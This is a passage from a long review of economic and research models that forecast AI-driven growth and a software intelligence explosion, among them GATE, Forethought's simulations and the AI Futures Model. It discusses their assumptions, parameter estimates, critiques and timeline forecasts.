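GATE's default values help explain why the surge comes so soon. Its largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the world has 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI. The planner could move that computation to training and make the largest run 200 times bigger within a year, without any new chips. With the 300-fold allowance for thinking time, capability would then be very near X₀, the point where automation begins to rise.

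In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both gave the forecast a probability of about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that the housing stock could grow, or clinical trials speed up, so quickly. Benzell argued that even if AGI arrived immediately, it could take over at most the quarter or so of work that people do remotely, because there would be no time to build robots for the rest.

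On the most pessimistic settings the playground allowed, Benzell still got 10 per cent growth in 2030. When Fradkin reduced the gap between X₀ and X₁, which delays the start of automation, the surge moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that the date depended on a number nobody knows.

Potlogea and Ho call 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying general patterns and warns that some settings produce errors in the optimisation.

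### Uncertainty and research spillovers

While developing GATE, Epoch AI looked for missing forces that would make the forecast less extreme, and built two of them into optional add-ons. One accounts for research spillovers. Much of the benefit of a company's discovery goes to competitors and customers, so companies do less research than would be best for the world. With the add-on, the planner underestimates the effect of research spending, for example by a factor of ten, and never corrects the complete plan it makes on that basis.

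The other add-on makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The planner considers several possible curves that coincide at first, but all except one level off before full automation. Potlogea and Ho give equal chances to a curve that stops at 30 per cent of tasks and one that reaches 100 per cent. The planner can't tell them apart until AI either passes 30 per cent or fails to, so it has to weigh the possibility that further investment will be wasted.

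The spillover add-on by itself barely changes investment in 2025, because with λ at 0.14 a tenfold cut in research spending slows progress by only 28 per cent. Adding uncertainty reduces initial investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which is still about 40 times what the four companies spent.

Potlogea and Ho then combined both add-ons with the assumption that people whose tasks AI takes over never work again. Simulated world growth was 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. Growth still passed 30 per cent around the time of full automation. They conclude that bottlenecks delay the acceleration but rarely prevent it.

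That conclusion assumes that full automation is possible. The uncertainty add-on makes the planner unsure of the true curve, but that curve always reaches 100 per cent. The simulations therefore show what would follow if computation could eventually automate everything, but they are not evidence that it can. Benzell similarly argued that a model of AI and growth should at least allow for a future in which growth never takes off.

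### What reviewers would change

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for separating software progress, which improves every chip, from hardware progress, which improves only new ones. He had not seen this distinction in earlier work. His main concern was that ρ never changes. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, so it could complement people at one stage and compete with them at another. Benzell objected that the same ρ applies to every pair of tasks, such as trimming hedges and driving buses. He expects a minority of closely linked tasks to cause most of the bottlenecks, so he recommends a more negative ρ.

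Golub also said some of GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running AI are controversial. GATE assumes that a larger model needs less computation to do a hard task than a smaller one that has to run for longer. But developers usually charge most per word for their largest models, and the paper doesn't explain in enough detail why a larger model would be cheaper for the whole task.

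GATE also has no companies. Benzell noted that about five leading laboratories train similar models in parallel, whereas GATE's planner never duplicates a training run. Because the model has no markets, it produces no wages, share prices or interest rates that economists could compare with real ones. Zvi adds in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which would matter most in a world without a takeoff.

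Another omission may make GATE's growth figures too low, as the paper acknowledges. The model holds the technology level A fixed, so AI never invents a better drug or a more efficient factory. If AI could raise A, output would become infinite at a finite date under many settings, as in Roodman's model, and the planner's problem would have no sensible solution.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who expects much faster progress, reviewed GATE. He objected that it effectively ignores superhuman AI, which might do research or build chip factories in ways that people can't. He also noted that it doesn't account separately for the compute used in experiments. When he ran the playground's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less extreme than his own median forecast. One reason is that better AI in GATE doesn't directly improve software, and speeds up research only by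 making the economy richer.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reaches a very different result in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain from many small improvements is roughly the share of the economy they affect multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Including the investment this would encourage, he forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

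According to OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI*, Acemoglu expects AI to do only about 5 per cent of tasks profitably within that time. A productivity gain of 0.66 per cent then implies an average saving of about 13 per cent on those tasks.

His disagreement with Epoch AI is mostly about these inputs. In GATE's production function, unlimited free AI labour for 5 per cent of tasks would raise output by only 5 to 9 per cent if capital were fixed, or less than 1 per cent a year over a decade. GATE projects much faster growth because, in the model, AI soon does 30 per cent of tasks and then more, at a falling cost. Acemoglu bases his inputs on existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it helps, so his figure is a reasonable starting point if AI stays roughly as useful as it was in those studies. It is much less informative about the 2040s, or about a decade in which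 AI improves as fast as it has recently.

Many forecasts lie between the two. In a model from RAND, a policy research organisation, an economy with fully autonomous AI grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than one where AI only assists people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

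In reply to sceptics, Potlogea and Ho say that they added the main features of AI development, and the obstacles that sceptics mention, to a standard economic model and still usually found a large acceleration. They argue that everyone should put the probability of growth above 30 per cent a year by the end of the century between 1 and 99 per cent. GATE supports this modest claim for anyone who thinks full automation has a reasonable chance.

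Their claim about investment is weaker. The planner spends more on AI than investors actually do, which they take as some evidence that the world invests too little in it, though they admit that they can't identify the main cause of the gap. But investors may be spending less because they know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. Golub adds that companies ignore some of the harm their research could do, such as helping people make biological weapons, so a planner who cared only about human welfare might want to slow that research down.

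## Models of AI improving its own software

In GATE, better AI speeds up software research only by making the world richer. Other models leave out the economy and hold the number of chips and people fixed to test whether AI could keep speeding up its own development through better software alone, a process researchers call a software intelligence explosion. This matters for long forecasts because software can change much faster than chip factories can. If the feedback is strong enough, progress that would otherwise take a decade could arrive within a year or two of full automation.

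### The threshold

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to software efficiency S. Putting S in place of R in the idea production function, S′ = R^λ · S^(1−β), and dividing by S gives the growth rate, up to a constant:

S′/S = S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, even with no outside help, and it falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

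Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect when β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Second doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
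| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20 years |

Duplicated work makes a λ of 1.2 unrealistic, but a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 gives the same r. Each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so the acceleration is gentler. Progress accelerates whenever r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, and it accelerates more sharply the further λ exceeds β.

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, argues that infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It says these models neglect the time AI needs to complete one round of the feedback loop. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, however high r is. Growth can then be faster than exponential without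 becoming infinite.

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison and found that software efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which implies an r above 1.

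Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The estimates for computer vision and language models come from Ho and Whitfill, who warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise.

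### How much progress in a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates how fast progress would become and when it would stop, which can't be inferred from an r above 1. The simulation starts when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

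The model combines labour and compute into research effort using a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. With compute fixed, only labour grows as software improves, which halves the assumed λ of 0.6 to an effective 0.3. The median β is 0.25, so the median r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
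| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effective λ, after allowing for fixed compute | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900x because researchers duplicate work and compute is scarce. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it multiplies the pace by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15x. Five AI researchers surveyed gave speed-ups of 2x to 20x for AI progress as a whole. Their average of 5x implies about 10x for software, if software accounts for half of all progress. Davidson and Houlden chose a slightly lower median, partly because earlier AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

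Their estimate of r starts from 1.4, based on computer vision. They double it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because some algorithms work only on ever larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because ideas become harder to find by 2030. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

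The limit depends on the 10^24 FLOP that a brain uses to learn, as Cotra's lifetime anchor does. The paper assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, so matching human efficiency would save four orders of magnitude, give or take two. Davidson and Houlden add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because a brain gets little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material, and works within biological constraints. They regard this as one of the model's greatest uncertainties. At recent rates, each order of magnitude corresponds to about a year of AI progress.

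At each step, the simulation doubles software efficiency, adds the time this took, and calculates the length of the next doubling from the current r. It also lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero at the limit. With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days, against three months before automation. Progress speeds up by about a third over the next 15 doublings and then slows as r falls below 1. If eight doublings count as a year of ordinary AI progress, since software supplies half of that progress, the first year brings about 4.4 years' worth. (This run is a hand calculation with the paper's equations.)

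| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The one-year probabilities are almost the same as those from the initial speed-up alone. Three years' progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before, and ten years' progress requires 20 times. The prior gives a 60 per cent chance that the initial speed-up is at least 6x and a 17 per cent chance that it is at least 20x. Over a year, the gains from feedback in some runs roughly cancel the losses from diminishing returns in others. Feedback matters more over shorter periods, since the initial speed-up alone would give a 21 per cent chance of three years' progress in four months and zero chance of ten years' progress.

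The forecast of three years' progress in one therefore depends heavily on a few researchers' guesses and a simple formula for the day when automation is complete, and much less on whether r is 1.1 or 1.3. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each generation of AI hardly changes the forecast. When the simulation starts before full automation and AI's help builds up over five years, the probability of ten years' progress in one rises to 32 per cent. That version also uses a higher r and a more distant limit, because it begins with less advanced software.

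### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Forethought converts gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single measure of research labour is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

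His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work that a chip does on those tasks. Making AI more efficient without widening its abilities eventually stops helping, because people still have to do the other tasks. Widening its abilities alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs two returns to exceed 1, one for efficiency and one for capability.

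Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks to represent how researchers spend their hours. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and gets a capability return of 3.45.

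In 49 per cent of his simulations, both returns exceed 1. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input distributions to cover the published evidence. His more robust result is that efficiency is the lower return in 80 per cent of runs. Learning efficiency's growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

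The finding that capability is growing fast enough depends on METR's tasks resembling real research. If the horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, Tadepalli's assumptions imply that AI automates 92 per cent of the remaining human work each year. OpenAI's data on two-to-four-hour research tasks suggest a much slower rate. Between March and October, the share of these tasks that its agents couldn't complete on their own fell at about 46 per cent a year. That rate would cut the capability return to about 0.8. The data are weak evidence because they cover one task length over seven months, but they show that capability could also be the bottleneck.

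### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. They follow a small improvement in software once round the loop by multiplying three elasticities:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

If doubling software efficiency always doubled research effort, the last two terms would multiply to 1 and the condition would reduce to r > 1. In practice, better software might produce a more capable AI that adds either little or a great deal to research.

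The model uses 1 for r, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The third term is the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, or 6.5 points for each factor of e (about 2.7). The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. That is roughly the improvement that Claude Opus 4.8 would have to bring over Claude Opus 4.7.

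To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff in a 2026 survey estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though they expect the figure to be rising.

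The threshold could easily turn out to be lower than the present estimate. The tripling of software efficiency is an estimate from 2024, and the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold figure would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, below the present estimate. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 23 per cent.

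The 9 per cent figure is no more certain. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the effort, and each point adds about 4 per cent. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose score the calculation doesn't use. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If uplift reached 2x after the first 11 points and 4x after the next five, each of those five points added 15 per cent, which meets the threshold.

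The paper also suggests estimating the middle term from how much companies spend on running AI for research. Older data on the trade-off between better AI and more AI imply that this term is between 0.15 and 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Even at the higher value, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI for the loop to sustain itself. No company publishes that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the starting level.

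### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Even if the product passes 1, it may later fall back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of software research than with others, and growth to come in spurts as a result. If two processes each use half of the computing power for training and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law training can become at most twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the other process. Some improvements also have a limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double the share it uses.

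METR found similar diminishing returns in a test with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it may not be typical. Cunningham and colleagues take the result as a sign that the loop is still weak where it depends on running more AI.

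Software efficiency could also accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere keeps growing at its old rate. AI learns most easily from tasks that a program can score, which include making training code faster but not running a hospital or deciding which scientific question is worth asking. The ECI consists of benchmark results, and Naam complains that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, so such a narrow acceleration could appear as a sharp bend in the index and hardly affect the economy.

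### Compute for experiments

In Forethought's simulation, extra labour can make up for scarce chips. An earlier Forethought note calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, because millions of AI researchers might produce excellent ideas but have to wait to test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a lack of chips by thinking harder about each experiment, and the usual threshold for r applies. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software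 improved. In that case, a fixed team of people would already have been enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute, and the companies used much more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour replace each other easily. But experiments also came to require more compute, because researchers want to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from no substitution.

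Their data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the authors had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant over time and could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024.

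Davidson and Houlden reply that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford hasn't grown in recent years, because each one has become more expensive, yet software has kept improving. This is good evidence that progress at the recent rate doesn't need a growing number of large experiments, but weaker evidence that the same number would be enough for progress eight or thirty times as fast.

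Companies could test this directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measuring what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Data that nobody has written

Training data could also run short. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. He doesn't expect a shortage of quantity to matter much during a software intelligence explosion, because part of improving the software is making models learn the same thing from less data, and because researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

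Data quality is more of a problem. Developers now improve training data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, or by having AI rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, which takes more thought and more compute. Davidson accepts that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have been progress in data. If so, forecasts that extrapolate that progress are too optimistic about improvement beyond human level.

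He calls the coverage problem a "paradigm tax". Today's AI understands the transformer, the design behind current language models, because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. A design invented by AI would have no such material. An AI that matches human researchers on familiar methods might therefore fall behind them on its own discoveries, until it had generated enough examples or become able to learn from fewer.

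Davidson thinks both problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 10 and 8 months and each became 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 15 and 12 months. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

This argument is sound if the handicap stays constant. But AI's tenth new design might be further than its first from anything people have written about, so the handicap could grow. In the example with r at 1.2, a handicap that grew by 15 per cent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Davidson instead expects the handicap to disappear once AI can learn from as few examples as a person can. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says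 such learning will probably require new paradigms. If so, the forecast depends on a discovery whose difficulty nobody can estimate from past trends.

Davidson sees a more serious obstacle in algorithms that work better only with more training compute. With chips fixed, progress might be half as fast, which would halve r and could easily prevent the acceleration. He counts this as a shortage of compute, not of data. His 2025 estimate already includes a similar correction, from 3 to 1.7, so halving the median of 1.2 would count much of the effect twice.

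A lack of data could still delay the effects on the rest of the economy. Even a superhuman AI researcher would initially know little about how a particular factory or accounts department works. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work, AI would have 300 years of experience of each occupation within four months. He expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although companies may refuse to share data that give them an advantage. This one-year estimate is much less secure than his argument about software research because it depends on agreements between thousands of organisations as well as on AI.

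### Is AI research speeding up?

AI is now clearly useful to the people who build it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, and a 4x gain reported by Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with people's, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched people. Results from companies' own tests are less consistent. Their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging.

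In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, staff reported being 12 times as productive, while capability scores accelerated 1.9-fold. Forethought's effective λ of 0.3 can partly reconcile these figures. With that λ, 12 times as much labour makes software progress 2.1 times as fast. If software is half of all progress, overall progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

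A faster pace doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Adding useful AI labour speeds up research even if r is 0.5, but in that case the gain fades unless developers keep adding labour or chips. Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would have to show that each software improvement brings the next one sooner after accounting for that growth, and a single rise in the trend isn't enough to show this.

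Cunningham's threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point offers a partial test. The 12x in METR's assessment is three times the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. If research effort had risen as much, the increase would exceed the threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than seven ECI points above Mythos Preview, or three and a half points if labour is only half of research effort.

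## The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses one set of equations to cover the whole period from the present to superintelligence. Forethought's main simulation begins on the day AI replaces a company's researchers, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it several times in 2026. Kwa's eight-parameter simplification leaves out research taste, which in the full model largely determines what happens once AI can do all the coding.

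### Three stages

As in Kwa's version, software efficiency grows according to Jones's equation, but research effort is now the product of two quantities:

S′ = T · X · S^(1−β)

T is research taste, meaning how much the company learns from an average experiment. X is how fast it runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste.

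| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all of a company's programmers, using 5% of its compute, and get as much done as they would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also match the taste of the best human researcher, so that the company no longer needs any |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Perform virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top human experts |
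| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice their lead over the median professional |

In the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks and people concentrate on the rest. A hundred times as much coding labour makes coding only about ten times as fast, because programmers can't divide up the work perfectly. Even if coding were instantaneous, researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. The modellers are very unsure how much this matters. Their 90 per cent interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times.

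In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers. Lifland's December inputs assume that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and faster once AI passes the best human researchers there. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI has the taste of a median AI company researcher by May 2030, when coding is about ten times as fast as it would be without AI.

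In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Some simulations go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence comes only after more chips are available. The model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for the last two milestones are less reliable than its date for the Automated Coder.

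Even the Automated Coder milestone is somewhat vague. AI Futures Project usually describes it as the point where a company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for coding. A reader objected that no company will face this choice, so two forecasters could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached and have no way to settle it. AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but had considered several alternatives and thought they were all worse.

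### The time horizon anchor

Predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute it needs. In the December version, the modellers based this estimate on METR's time horizons. They plotted the horizons against effective compute instead of calendar date, and extrapolated to the length they thought an Automated Coder would need. The predicted arrival date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, so a shortage of chips delays it and help from AI brings it forward.

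Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree widely about the required task length. Lifland's median is 125 years of work for one person, with the AI succeeding 80 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo's median was three years, but he lowered it to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland thinks they differ mainly because Kokotajlo would accept a less reliable AI, and because they count time differently for tasks that many people do in parallel.

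The date also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Kwa objected that this one parameter could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The table below shows why, using an AI with an 80 per cent horizon of one hour whose next doubling takes five months. This simplified calculation assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and steady growth in effective compute.

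| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to reach a one-year horizon (11 doublings) | Time to reach a 125-year horizon (18 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.95 times | 3.6 years | 5.0 years |
| The same | 4.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.05 times | 5.9 years | 11.7 years |

In the full model the spread is wider, because growth in compute and staff slows over time, which delays the late paths further. The required horizon matters less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Raising it from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, or 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. When Lifland made this change to Kokotajlo's April inputs, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.

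Lifland defends the shrinking doublings in episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. He argues that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. He also thinks going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, because planning and correcting mistakes help with long tasks of any kind. He gives a 90 per cent probability to some shrinking.

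This is a good argument that the trend will eventually bend, but it doesn't show when. To choose a value for the parameter, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without knowing what his estimates implied for it, and then fitted the curve to them. He also gave past data a little weight, though he finds this odd because his belief in an eventual bend hardly depends on it. In the interview he says the method's two big limitations are the shape of the curve and the disagreement about the level needed for full coding automation. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential in December, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. It moved back to 2030 when he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024.

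### Coding uplift and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other anchors in August and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They illustrate it with a three-parameter model. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides.

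Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other rows below use the same formula with one input changed.

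| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x now | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x now | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |

The range of 1.2x to 4x for present uplift reflects conflicting estimates. A METR trial found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because of who took part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April 2026.

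The doubling time is based mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who think the growth is slower.

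The surveys are a weak basis for a trend. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. Subtracting 1 also magnifies errors in the early figure. If the true uplift in the first survey was 1.1x, the extra speed rose thirtyfold instead of twelvefold. The modellers say that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration itself was growing, which is true if staff overstate the extra speed by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total productivity by a constant factor.

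The full model uses the same evidence in a more complicated way. The modellers fit a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do to both the present uplift and its growth rate, then read off the effective compute at which AI can do every task. Unlike Kwa's curve, theirs has a ceiling above 100 per cent, so it reaches full automation at a definite point, and uplift grows faster than exponentially as that point approaches. The median uplift at full automation is 32x. The simple version uses 20x because AI can do some tasks by less efficient methods than the full model allows for.

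A reader of the August update questioned whether uplift can show that AI will be able to work without people. However much AI multiplies programmers' output, the result is zero if there are no programmers. The ceiling above 100 per cent avoids this problem, but nobody has measured it. The modellers chose it because they expect AI to do all coding tasks eventually.

The revenue anchor extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of that size takes roughly a year at the present rate. The modellers expect revenue growth to slow, and use a current rate of five to seven times a year, or tenfold every 14 to 17 months. Each forecaster then guesses a company's annual revenue when it has just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute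 a company uses to serve customers.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs, and every anchor relies on the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in that forecast would shift all the dates together. The modellers concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

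The uplift anchor answers much of Kwa's objection. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x delays the Automated Coder by only four months, and the trend stays close to exponential until near the end, so its curvature matters less. The main uncertainty is now present uplift, and varying it from 1.2x to 4x moves the arrival date by 20 months. Companies could narrow that range with better experiments, but no experiment today can show how hard it is to get from a 100-year task to a 500-year one.

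### A taste-only singularity

Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding add little. The modellers therefore ask whether better research taste could keep progress accelerating without more compute or further gains in coding. They call such acceleration a taste-only singularity, and it happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

In the median case in December, taste doubles with every 16-fold rise in software efficiency, but the same rise makes further progress 2.4 times as hard. Research therefore slows to 2/2.4, or 83 per cent, of its previous pace, so each doubling of taste takes 20 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take 7.4 years.

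The general formula for the length of each doubling, relative to the one before, is:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

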